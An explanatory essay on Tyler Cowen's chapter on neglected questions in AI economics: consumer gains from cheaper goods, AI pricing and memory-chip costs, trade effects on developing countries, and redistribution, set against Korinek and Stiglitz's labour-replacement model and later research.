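# Tyler Cowen's "Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence"

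## The comment, the paper it answered and the agenda that followed

*Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* is a five-page chapter by the American economist Tyler Cowen. It began as a comment on another paper at a conference in Toronto in September 2017, and the University of Chicago Press published it in May 2019 in the conference volume, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*. Economists writing about AI at the time mostly asked how replacing workers with machines affects domestic jobs and wages. Cowen granted that this matters and raised three other questions: which consumers gain when AI makes things cheaper, which countries gain and which lose, and what form redistribution would have to take if few people worked.

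Cowen holds a chair in economics at George Mason University in Virginia and chairs the Mercatus Center there. He writes the economics blog Marginal Revolution with Alex Tabarrok, according to the contributor page *Tyler Cowen* in Athenaeum Review.

### The Toronto conference

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) held the conference, its first on the economics of AI, on 13 and 14 September 2017. The organisers, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, reprint part of the invitation in their *Introduction* to the volume. They had asked economists to imagine that the leaders of their field had met in 1995, just before the internet began to change whole industries, to plan research on it. About 30 economists would now do the same for AI, with an agenda meant to last 20 years.

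AI had not yet spread widely, so there was little to measure. People either reasoned from theory or used factory robots as a stand-in, and the organisers let them speculate. Three pioneers of machine learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, came to describe what the technology could do and might soon do.

Each paper had a discussant. The programme, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists Cowen on the second afternoon as discussant of a paper on "worker-replacing technological change" by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Cowen (2017) confirmed the role in a blog post that month. The editors later let discussants stray from the papers they had discussed, and Cowen's printed chapter never mentions Korinek or Stiglitz. Their model still makes it easier to see what Cowen was adding.

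### The model that Cowen was answering

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) complain that economists set too easy a goal when they show only that technology *can* make everybody better off. They want to know how to bring about such a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off.

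Their simplest model has a machine that does whatever a worker does. The economy makes output Y from capital K (buildings, equipment) and from labour, which is the sum of human labour H and machine labour M:

Y = F(K, H + M)

The plus sign does the work. Employers do not care which kind of labour they hire, so a human earns what a machine earns: the extra output that one more unit of labour brings. Call that wage w, and call the return on a unit of capital r. Korinek and Stiglitz assume that doubling both inputs doubles output, and under that assumption the payments to labour and capital exactly use up what the economy makes:

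(H + M)·w + K·r = Y

Now add one small unit of machine labour. Output rises by w, and the new unit earns w, so it takes home everything it added. The changes in everybody else's income must therefore sum to zero:

(H + M)·Δw + K·Δr = 0

The wage falls and the return on capital rises because labour has become more plentiful relative to capital. Capital's owners have done nothing to earn this gain, which at the margin exactly equals what the existing labour loses.

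Korinek and Stiglitz leave the function F general. A numerical example can use a common textbook form, Y = K^(1/3) (H + M)^(2/3), starting with 100 units each of capital (K) and human labour (H) and no machine labour (M).

| Case | Output | Wage per unit of labour | All human wages | Machine earnings | Income of K's owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: K = 100, M = 0 | 100 | 0.67 | 66.7 | 0 | 33.3 |
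| Machines arrive: K = 100, M = 100 | 158.7 | 0.53 | 52.9 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| Capital catches up: K = 200, M = 100 | 200 | 0.67 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| K is land and machines multiply: K = 100, M = 700 | 400 | 0.33 | 33.3 | 233.3 | 133.3 |

When the machines arrive, output rises by about 59% and the wage falls by about 21%. The owners of capital gain 19.6 while human workers lose 13.8, so the owners could fully compensate the workers for their loss and still be better off.

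What happens next depends on what K is. If it is ordinary capital, its higher return attracts investment. Once capital has doubled too, the wage returns to its original level, though workers' share of output has fallen from two thirds to one third. Korinek and Stiglitz think this "would not be too bad" for workers who do not mind how much others have.

If K is land, nobody can double it. Land is a scarce factor, meaning an input whose supply cannot easily be increased, so the wage stays down, and adding machines lowers it further. In the last row of the table, machine labour has grown to 700 units, the human wage has halved and the landowners' income has quadrupled. The machines' owners also receive a large sum, but anyone can build more machines, so competition keeps their return near the cost of building them. The lasting gains go to the landowners as rent, which is income from owning something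 scarce, above what is needed to keep it in use. Korinek and Stiglitz add that workers can lose even where wages do not fall, because they must bid against richer people for land to live on.

Korinek and Stiglitz propose compensating workers by taxing the rent. A tax on wages discourages work and a tax on new investment discourages investment, but a tax on land doesn't change the amount of land, so it raises money without distorting anyone's choices. In the last row, landowners gain 100 and workers lose 33.3, so a tax of a third of the landowners' gain would cover the workers' loss. They conclude that labour-replacing innovation can be a Pareto improvement as long as the state can levy such taxes. They admit that capital is harder to tax this way, because the tax collector would have to distinguish old equipment, which has had a windfall, from new equipment, which a tax would deter.

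Whether anyone with power would levy the tax is a separate problem. In a footnote, Korinek and Stiglitz call the political issues important and perhaps harder, but "beyond the scope of this paper". They still warn that rich innovators may use their influence to resist redistribution, and they briefly discuss jobs as a source of meaning. The working paper came out three months after the conference and thanks "our discussant Tyler Cowan", so either passage may have been written before or after Cowen's comment.

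### What Cowen put on the list

Cowen divides the chapter into three numbered parts. The first is about consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay for something and the price paid. AI may lower the price of what people buy as well as the price of their labour. How far it lowers prices depends largely on marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, which is close to zero for a copy of a program but well above zero for a device. The second part is about trade. If factories need hardly any workers, low wages in poor countries no longer attract them. In the third part, Cowen uses Brunei and Qatar as examples of countries where citizens already do little of the work, and asks what that implies for democracy and for people's sense of their own standing.

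Cowen, like Korinek and Stiglitz, expects scarce factors such as energy, and possibly land, to limit production once robots can build robots. Korinek and Stiglitz see this as close to good news, because the state can tax those factors without doing harm. Cowen worries that a government through which nearly all income passes may be able to buy off its opponents. The abstract on the bureau's website (Cowen 2018) goes further than the chapter and raises the possibility that corruption makes redistribution on that scale impractical.

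The volume's editors, Agrawal and colleagues, placed the chapter last in their section on growth, jobs and inequality. They present it as a call for a different emphasis and name its three subjects. They quote the sentence in which Cowen promises "some recompense on the consumer side" to people who lose a job or wages to a robot, and they mention the danger to developing countries. They leave out the redistribution of status, probably the most unusual idea in the five pages, and Cowen's warning that costly hardware could keep goods from becoming cheap. Cowen chose to reprint that warning when announcing the book on Marginal Revolution in June 2019. The editors also count Cowen among the contributors who touch on regulating truly intelligent machines, though the chapter doesn't discuss regulation.

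Cowen also gives no dates, probabilities or growth rates, and he raises no questions about forecasting or AI safety. He asks how consumer surplus is distributed but not how to measure it. Nor does he discuss the market power of the firms that make AI. This omission directly affects his argument, because prices fall towards marginal cost when rivals compete, but a seller without rivals can keep them high. Korinek and Stiglitz, by contrast, spend several pages on the rents that innovators earn from patents and dominant positions.

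### Cowen on the pace of growth

Cowen has since estimated how much AI will add to growth, and the estimate has barely changed. In August 2023 Cowen's best guess, in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), was that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual growth in the United States. Over 50 years, compounding makes that a large difference. An income of $80,000 growing at 2% a year reaches about $215,000, while at 2.5% it reaches about $275,000. In February 2025 Cowen's *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) put the figure at half a point, "very much a guess". A description of Cowen's keynote at a New York conference in May 2026, copied in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), has growth rising from about 2% to about 2.5%.

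Cowen gives his reasons in the 2025 post. Sectors that improve slowly, such as government and universities, tend to take up a growing share of the economy, and these sectors will adopt AI late or badly. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the pace of new medicines will depend on how fast the regulator approves them. When people and AI work together, the weakest member may determine how well the team performs, and that member will soon be the human. Electricity took perhaps forty years to spread, and American growth has stayed near 2% through enormous changes in technology, for reasons Cowen says he does not fully understand. He told *The Economist* in July 2025 that as AI gets stronger, the weaknesses of the other factors of production become tighter constraints (reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, 2025).

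Cowen disagrees with Korinek and Stiglitz more sharply here than he does in the chapter. Their M is an increase in the supply of labour, but Cowen now doubts that "an increase in labor supply" describes AI well. In their model people become redundant and land becomes scarce, whereas Cowen later identifies people, with their habits and institutions, as the bottleneck.

Better models would not refute Cowen's argument, because it concerns everything around the AI, and he says he is optimistic about the models themselves. Measured growth well above 2.5% would count against it. But one can accept that bottlenecks matter without accepting his estimate of half a percentage point. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, also expect long lags between capabilities and output, yet they suggest 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Anthropic,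 the maker of the Claude models, has published scenarios of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4%, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). The lowest, which Anthropic calls "modest", is close to the 2.5% that Cowen's estimate implies.

### The agenda for transformative AI

In September 2025, eight years after the Toronto conference, the NBER held a conference at Stanford on the economics of transformative AI. The term means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and in less time. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) traces this definition to Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it in 2016 for the funder Open Philanthropy. The likely power of AI had been open to debate in Toronto, but the Stanford organisers told authors to assume that the technology exists and to work out what follows for their own subject, as Agrawal, Brynjolfsson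 and Korinek recount in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*.

Some of the sixteen papers cover topics that Cowen left out. Athey and Scott Morton write about the market power of AI providers, and Coyle and Poquiz write about what economic statistics fail to measure. Chad Jones estimates how much a society should spend on reducing the risk that AI destroys it, with a baseline of around 16% of GDP a year.

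The organisers also wrote their own agenda, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), which names nine "Grand Challenges". Growth, innovation and income distribution are the familiar ones. Two more are about power: who gets to make decisions, and geoeconomics, the use of economic strength between states. The other four are the flow of information, the safety risks of AI, human well-being and the dynamics of the transition.

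Some of these overlap with Cowen's questions, but there is little sign that his chapter inspired them. In introducing the 2025 volume, Agrawal and colleagues say that it builds on the 2019 one and quote at length from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's chapter there, but they do not mention Cowen's. The economics index RePEc lists no works that cite Cowen's chapter, though such indexes miss citations, so this is only weak evidence of neglect. Korinek is a possible link, since he had Cowen as a discussant in 2017 and helped to write the agenda in 2025, but by then economists had plenty of other reasons to think about geopolitics and well-being.

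The same circle published a three-paragraph statement on 13 July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed at first, including sixteen Nobel laureates, and the number was soon approaching 2,000. The signatories write that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They write that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to steer AI to complement people. Cowen signed, as Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* reports, and so did Stiglitz, according to a transcript of Cato Institute's *AI must we act now*.

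John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who signed, replied that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence is already a programme for displacing people from meaningful work, so declining to steer is also a choice. Cowen's signature is consistent with his forecast of an extra half point of growth, though the combination is a little odd. The signatories commit themselves only to what AI "may" and "could" do, and a person can think a fast transformation is unlikely and still want economists to prepare for it.

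## Cheaper goods and who gains as a consumer

Automation may lower workers' wages, but it also makes the goods that machines produce cheaper for them to buy. Cowen points to the Industrial Revolution, which mechanised work in fields and factories but also made food cheaper and more reliable, and created a bigger and more varied market for books. He expects smart software to bring similar gains in education and manufactured goods, so AI's overall effect "could be more egalitarian" than the job losses alone would suggest.

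Cowen gives no numbers for this, but a simple example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a worker's pay falls by 20%, automated goods become 50% cheaper, and the worker keeps buying the same things.

| Share of spending on automated goods | Cost of the old shopping basket (before = 100) | What the lower pay buys (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90 | 89 |
| 40% | 80 | 100 |
| 50% | 75 | 107 |

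The worker gains about 7% if automated goods were half of spending, but loses about 11% if they were a fifth. The break-even share is the pay cut divided by the price cut, or 20/50 = 40%. People also tend to buy more of what has become cheaper, which helps them. If the worker keeps spending the same fraction of pay on automated goods, and so buys more of them, the break-even share drops to about 32%.

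Cheaper goods make up for lower pay only if they already took up a large part of the budget. Cheaper food did so much for the poor in the nineteenth century because food took up much of their budget, whereas software takes up very little of anyone's. The compensation Cowen promises people who lose their jobs to robots is also limited, because lower prices only make the money a person has go further. Someone with no pay, savings or benefits gains nothing, while a pensioner or a worker whose job AI doesn't affect gets the lower prices without losing income.

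### Why the cost structure matters

Cowen asks whether firms will produce the new goods at constant, increasing or declining cost. With declining cost, a firm spends a lot up front and little on each further unit, so the cost per unit falls as output grows. If a program costs $100 million to write and nothing to copy, a million buyers must pay $100 each to cover that, but 100 million buyers need to pay only $1 each. A device that costs the same $100 million to design, plus $80 per unit for parts and assembly, would still cost $81 per unit with 100 million buyers.

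The difference matters most to poor buyers. The software firm can charge $50 in a rich country and $2 in a poor one for the same product, and still make money on every $2 sale. Economists call this price discrimination, a term Cowen added in brackets when he quoted this part of the chapter on Marginal Revolution. The device maker loses money on any sale below $80, however much its rich customers pay. Marginal cost is the lowest price at which a seller can keep serving poor buyers without a subsidy.

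Cowen's positive example is the mobile phone in Africa. Phones are quite cheap there, they have made businesses much easier to run, and people enjoy using them to talk to each other. Hardly any Africans worked in phone factories, so automating those factories eliminated few jobs in Africa. Cowen argues that the more production clusters in a few places, the more people elsewhere will experience new technology mainly as consumers.

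The phone is a slightly awkward example because it is hardware, and in the next paragraph Cowen names hardware as a possible problem, since its costs are more likely to be constant or rising. The best phones depend a lot on new materials as well as code, and a really powerful AI device might need expensive portable equipment. Cowen doesn't claim to know how this will turn out.

### What has happened to the price of AI

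AI turned out to be a bit of both. Training a model has a large upfront cost, as with software, but every answer also uses chip time and electricity, so one more answer is never quite free. The expensive hardware that worried Cowen exists, but most of it is in data centres, where many users share it and can reach it from an ordinary phone.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of running AI models at a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year between April 2024 and November 2025. They measured performance with standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. They attribute about a factor of three a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stiffer competition. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives "very roughly" the same range. If prices fell tenfold a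 year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that prices fall about 94% a year, after accounting for models now giving longer answers. Prices fall like this only if sellers compete, and so far they do. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, find that open-source models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. But all these figures rely on test scores, and Epoch AI warns that small, cheap models tend to do better on tests than in real use, so the true fall may be smaller.

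The cost of running the best available models, by contrast, has been rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, because the models are bigger and reason at greater length. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that the price of a token, the word fragment by which providers charge, fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, but that flagship models show no clear downward trend. Poorer buyers therefore get last year's best model for very little, which is a good deal for help with homework or a letter to the landlord, but a worse one for a freelancer whose competitors can pay for the newest model.

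Meanwhile, some AI chips have become more expensive to rent, much as Cowen feared hardware might. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the cost of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, had risen 40% by spring 2026. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median hourly price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the price for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of the rise may come from better chips joining the newest group, but the price of the same chip has also gone up. IntuitionLabs found that one provider's hourly price for an H100 rose from $3.29 in August 2026 to $3.99 in October.

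So far, better software has more than made up for rising chip rents. If algorithms cut the chip time per answer to a third while rents rise 40%, an answer still costs less than half of what it did. That saving would shrink quickly if algorithmic progress slowed.

Most of OpenAI's users pay nothing. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) cites about 15.5 million subscribers to the company's standard paid plan and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so at least 96% of users were on the free version. Offering a free version beside a paid one is close to the price discrimination Cowen had in mind, except that the two versions differ in quality. Cowen expected zero prices for social networks, where another member costs almost nothing and makes the network more useful to everyone else. A chatbot's free users take up chip time that subscribers, advertisers or investors have to pay for, so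 chatbots seem less likely than Facebook to stay free.

Korinek and McKelvey raise the more worrying possibility that AI prices could fall more slowly, or even rise, once AI can do a whole job. Today a new model competes with last year's model, which keeps prices falling, but buyers may then compare its price with a human wage instead. Consumers would lose the compensation of falling prices at about the time wages came under the most pressure. However, if chips were plentiful and many firms competed, no seller could charge close to a human wage for long.

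### AI's effect on cheap phones

AI has also made phones, Cowen's own example of a cheap good, more expensive. Data centres and phones both need memory chips. In September 2026 the GSMA, the trade body of mobile operators, warned that demand from AI was raising the cost of components and therefore the price of entry-level phones, as ITWeb's *AI boom threatens smartphone affordability* (2026) reports. Some 3.4 billion people live within reach of mobile broadband but do not use it, and the GSMA says the price of handsets is the biggest barrier.

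Rising memory prices affect the cheapest phones most because memory makes up so much of their cost. In the first quarter of 2026, memory accounted for almost 60% of the component cost of phones priced below $400, and more than 64% for phones below $99, according to Omdia figures cited in *Sub-$400 smartphone shipments to take a knock* (Mzekandaba, 2026). If memory is 64% of the component cost, a 50% rise in memory prices adds 32% to that cost. A maker selling at a thin margin can't absorb that. Omdia, a research firm, expected shipments of phones under $400 to fall by more than 22% in 2026.

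Smartphone shipments in Africa were 12% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier, which Counterpoint Research blames on the memory shortage (Davison 2026, *Memory crisis weighs on Africa's smartphone market*). By October the shortage had raised the price of flagship phones too (Gibson 2026, *RAMageddon puts pressure on smartphone prices*).

This fits what Cowen said about rising-cost goods, but it happens through a channel the chapter doesn't mention, in which rich buyers of AI outbid poor buyers of phones for the same memory chips. The higher cost may not be permanent, because memory makers can build more factories, which could end the shortage within a few years. For now, though, AI is getting cheaper while the phones that many people in poor countries would use to reach it are getting more expensive.

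### What chatbots are worth to their users

How much consumers gain depends on how much they value what they get, as well as on its price. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, tried to measure this gain for American chatbot users. Their measure was willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give up something they already have. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, for a single amount drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

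One person's yes or no provides little information, but many people's answers can be plotted as a curve of the share of users who would keep their AI at each price. The median is the price at which half would give it up, and the mean is the area under the curve up to $500. Multiplying the mean by the number of users and by twelve months gives the yearly consumer surplus.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
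|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean value per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users in the US | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Nguyen's updated estimate in *What is generative AI worth?* is that the surplus reached $183 billion in July 2026, up 58% in a year. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the latest growth came entirely from new users. For comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers worldwide paid $14.2 billion for such tools in 2025. Cowen had shared an earlier version of the surplus estimate in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, which compared $97 billion of surplus in 2024 with about $7 billion of revenue.

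The mean valuation is far higher than the median. Half of users would give up AI for a month for the price of a sandwich and a coffee, while 12% refused even $500. If every user valued AI at the median, the surplus in March 2026 would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. The mean is the right figure for calculating a total, but most of that total comes from a minority of users who value AI highly, and the total depends on answers near the $500 cap. The cap also lowers the estimate, because anyone who would hold out for $2,000 is counted at $500 at most.

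Other limits probably raise the estimate. Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people often name higher values when no money is at stake. They also tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably defend asking about giving up AI because users already have access to it, but the resulting surplus is likely to be higher than one based on what people would pay.

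Richer people valued the tools only slightly more, and once the researchers allowed for how often people used them, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. How often people used AI predicted its value far better than income did. If the average value really is about the same at every income, the gain is worth roughly $1,500 a year to each user, which is 6% of an income of $25,000 and 1% of an income of $150,000. That supports Cowen's claim about equality, at least among users, but the survey left out the 44% of American adults under 65 who did not use these tools.

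The survey also covers a much narrower kind of gain than Cowen described. He was thinking of cheaper schooling and manufactured goods, whereas a chatbot is mostly a new product. A worker on $50,000 who takes a 20% pay cut loses $10,000 a year. The mean value of a chatbot would offset about 15% of that loss, and the median value a little over 1%. Real compensation for lost wages will have to come from lower prices for the things consumers spend most of their money on.

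### What GDP leaves out

Few of these gains appear in gross domestic product (GDP), which counts what a country produces, mostly at the prices buyers pay. A free chatbot adds nothing to recorded household spending, as Coyle and Poquiz explain. Improvements in quality are also hard to measure. When a service gets better and its price stays the same, statisticians should record a fall in price, but their usual methods work much better for goods with stable features, such as cars, than for software that changes every few months. Price discrimination makes average prices hard to measure too, for example when an airline sets fares by each customer's browsing history.

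Measured output can even fall while people become better off. If a chatbot correctly tells a patient that a rash is harmless, the patient saves time and money, and measured output includes one fewer doctor's visit.

This biases the evidence on Cowen's question. Official figures show lost wages quickly but never show much of the gain to consumers, so they will tend to make automation look worse for ordinary people than it is. The size of this bias is hard to estimate. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all of AI's quality gains had passed straight into final goods, American growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They offer this only as an upper bound, and they do not think mismeasurement of AI distorts the headline figures much today.

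### Wealth in place of wages

Cowen suggests that people may not need much income if prices fall far enough. The usual advice to workers who face automation is to get more education and training. Cowen doesn't reject this advice, but adds that owning some capital or natural resources may be enough, because "wealth can serve as a substitute for income" when everything is cheap. He mentions three ways to arrange this: give everyone some land, pay each person a grant as a birthright, or hand out shares in a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund).

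If all prices fall by 80%, $10,000 buys what $50,000 did before. A fund that earns 4% a year would then need only $250,000 per person, instead of $1.25 million, to pay for the same goods each year.

Not everything may become cheaper. Software can lower the price of a lesson or a shirt, but it can't make more land where people want to live, and people who save money on everything else may spend it bidding for the same homes. AI also uses a lot of energy. Coyle and Poquiz collect forecasts that the power demand of American data centres will grow by 7% to 18% a year to 2030. Suppose a household used to spend $50,000 a year, 40% of it on housing and energy, and everything else becomes 80% cheaper.

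| Housing and energy prices | Cost of the old $50,000 basket | What $10,000 buys, at the old prices |
|---|---|---|
| Also fall 80% | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Stay the same | $26,000 | $19,200 |
| Rise 50% | $36,000 | $13,900 |
| Double | $46,000 | $10,900 |

If housing and energy stay at their old prices, more than half of the benefit is lost. If those prices double, a $10,000 grant is worth hardly more than it is today, even though most other things have become almost free.

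Cowen partly makes this objection himself. Right after proposing the grants, he says that energy, and possibly land, would still limit production, but he doesn't apply this to the cost of living. Automation might reduce the problem, since robots could build houses and solar farms more cheaply, and people without jobs would have less reason to live in expensive cities. The price of land itself would remain a problem, and Korinek and Stiglitz also expected it to hurt workers.

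The objection is much stronger against some of Cowen's grants than others. A fixed sum of money loses value as rents rise, but a person who owns a home, or land to build on, doesn't have to pay those rents. Shares in a fund that holds land and energy gain value as both become scarce. A government that acted on Cowen's idea would therefore do better to hand out scarce assets, or claims on them, than cash.

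## Which countries gain and which lose

Cowen describes two stages of trade in which technology first moves factory work to poorer countries and then takes it away. Those countries then lose the wages from making goods, though their people can generally still buy them cheaply.

Better communications first made it easier for firms to move production abroad, because managers could run a distant factory by phone and email. Cowen thinks Apple would have found it harder to finish the iPhone in China with the technology of a few decades ago. Firms hired more people in China and fewer low-skilled people at home, which pulled wages in the two places closer together. Further automation then removes the reason to go abroad, because a firm that employs hardly anyone gains little from low wages.

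Suppose a product costs $100 to make at home, including $30 for labour. Wages abroad are a fifth as high, but shipping and coordination add $10. Automation later cuts the home labour cost to $5.

| | Made at home | Made abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $70 + $30 labour = $100 | $70 + $6 labour + $10 = $86 |
| After automation | $70 + $5 labour = $75 | $70 + $1 labour + $10 = $81 |

Producing abroad saves four fifths of the labour cost but adds $10 per unit, so it is cheaper only when labour at home costs more than $12.50 per unit. The example leaves out the cost of the robots, but this doesn't affect the comparison if they cost the same in both places.

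AI may also reduce the $10 cost of shipping and coordination. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Meets Trade* that AI can help firms deal with foreign languages and regulations, though they consider the size of the effect uncertain. If the cost fell to $3, the foreign factory could supply the product for $74 and would keep the business. Its workers would still lose, because they would earn $1 per unit instead of $6, and the factory would have to sell six times as much to pay the same total wages.

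Cowen infers that some manufacturing may return to the United States and Western Europe, where it would create a small number of jobs for janitors. Poorer countries would lose the chance to industrialize through low wages, and Africa might never industrialize as Japan and South Korea did. People in manual jobs that can't be moved abroad could do fine. He suspects that the biggest effects on income distribution will be between countries. These would be hard to correct because voters who support redistribution at home are much less willing to pay for aid to distant countries.

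### Premature deindustrialization

Cowen takes the name for this problem from the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik. As a country grows richer, manufacturing's share of jobs normally rises as people leave farming, then falls as they move into services. Rodrik showed in a 2016 article that countries that industrialized recently reached the peak at lower incomes, and with a smaller share of workers in factories, than early industrializers did. Latin America was hit hard, while Asian countries largely escaped. He attributed the change to trade and labour-saving technology. The trend began before current AI, though AI could prolong it.

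Factories are hard to replace because they provided several benefits at once. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) lists jobs, foreign currency, tax revenue and a chance to learn from richer countries. East Asian countries started with cheap unskilled labour and gradually moved to more complex products.

### What happened when rich countries bought robots

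Mexico provides the clearest evidence for Cowen's fear. In *Robots and Reshoring*, Faber (2020) compared Mexican local labour markets between 1990 and 2015. An area was more exposed to American robots if many of its people had worked in export industries where American firms relied on Mexican imports and later installed robots. American firms might have bought robots in response to events in Mexico, so Faber used robot adoption in other countries to isolate the effect of the technology.

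In an area with average exposure, the share of people with jobs grew by 0.43 percentage points less than it would have without exposure. That is about 270,000 fewer jobs across Mexico, and low-educated machine operators suffered most. Exports and the number of exporting plants fell on a similar scale. Faber can't tell how much of the decline came from production returning to the United States and how much from production that never moved to Mexico.

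Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, studied Mexico from 2004 to 2014 and also found a loss of exports. One more American robot per thousand workers, about twice the actual increase, reduced growth in exports per worker by 6.7%. But they found no effect on wage employment, so the evidence is stronger for lost exports than for lost jobs.

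Studies of more countries find better results for poorer countries. Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers (2018), in *Robots, Tasks and Trade*, followed trade by country and industry for about two decades. When rich countries had 10% more robots per worker in an industry, their imports from poorer countries in that industry rose by 6.1%, mainly because automated factories produced more and needed more parts. Their exports to poorer countries rose by 11.8%, so the poorer countries sold more but also faced stronger competition. Faber points out that the rise in imports disappears in data for the United States alone, which may be why the Mexican results are worse.

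Whether a supplier gains or loses also depends on its place in the production chain. Using export records of individual Latin American firms, Baur, Flach and colleagues (2023) found in *North-South Trade* that a firm exported less when its own industry in the destination country adopted robots, but more when the industries that bought its products did. For example, a plant that assembles cars competes with the robots, while a plant that makes wiring for an automated car factory may get more orders. Baur and colleagues think the net effect on exporters was positive. In SUERF's *Robots, shoring patterns and employment*, Dijkstra and Wacker found that robots increased output in 15 manufacturing industries across 35 countries but did not change the split between domestic and foreign suppliers.

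Adidas's attempt at reshoring suggests that companies make shoes in Asia for reasons besides low wages. Its two "Speedfactories", in Germany and Atlanta, made 500,000 pairs of shoes a year with about 160 workers, while a typical factory abroad employed more than 1,000 people. In November 2019 the company announced that it would close both and use the technology at suppliers in Asia.

Robots have reduced exports from some poorer countries, but factories have not generally returned to rich countries. This doesn't rule out Cowen's second stage, in which he imagines a factory with almost no workers, because the robots in these studies still needed plenty of workers around them.

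### Call centres and programming

Factory robots are a poor guide to work that firms send abroad over the internet. By the same arithmetic, a customer call that costs $10 at home, including $8 for labour, would cost $4.60 abroad if wages there were a fifth as high and coordination added $1. In the experiments that Filippucci and colleagues cite, AI improved performance by 14% in customer service and 56% in coding. If every worker handled 14% more calls, the cost would fall to about $9.00 at home and $4.40 abroad. The work would stay abroad, but the same number of calls would need 12% fewer people.

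A call centre at home would become cheaper than one abroad only if its labour costs fell below $1.25 a call, which would require automating about 84% of the work. Hardly any jobs would then be left to bring home. Countries that sell these services therefore risk losing the work to software much more than to workers in rich countries.

AI could affect many workers in countries that export services. The Philippine outsourcing industry, much of it call centres, employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and was still growing. In India, Tata Consultancy Services, the largest software exporter, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff, but its chief executive blamed mismatched skills, not AI. These figures do not show a collapse, but they predate the AI systems of late 2026 and are little evidence of those systems' effects. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition,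 and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) write that some traded services, such as outsourced call centres, "may shrink materially".

### AI adoption and projected gains

Countries also differ in how much they use AI themselves. *Global trade linkages and the cross-country distribution of the gains from AI* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 4% of firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used AI intensively in their core business in 2024. The share ranged from 0.2% in Mexico to 7% in Ireland.

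They project the productivity gain of each sector over ten years by multiplying three numbers:

gain = improvement on a task × share of tasks that AI can help with × increase in the share of firms using AI

Filippucci and colleagues assume that AI raises productivity by 30% in the tasks it helps with. If AI can help with half of a sector's tasks and adoption rises by 40 percentage points, the sector's productivity rises by 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 6%. If adoption rises by only 5 points, the gain is 0.75%. They then put these gains into a model of world trade to estimate the effects on prices and incomes.

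| Countries | Addition to yearly growth in real income per person, slow to fast adoption (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Mexico, Colombia | about 0.03 to 0.2 |
| Indonesia, South Africa | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| India, China | 0.4 to 1 |
| Luxembourg, Switzerland, United States | 0.4 to 1.2 |

In the central scenario, OECD countries gain between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points of annual growth. After ten years, that would make incomes about 1% higher at the bottom of the range and 10% higher at the top.

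India and China do almost as well as the leaders, so the gap is not simply between rich and poor countries. But Filippucci and colleagues assume that AI leaves the employment rate unchanged, and they do not model firms bringing production or customer service home, so they leave out what worries Cowen most. India's figure needs a caveat because the country sells a lot of customer service to foreign firms.

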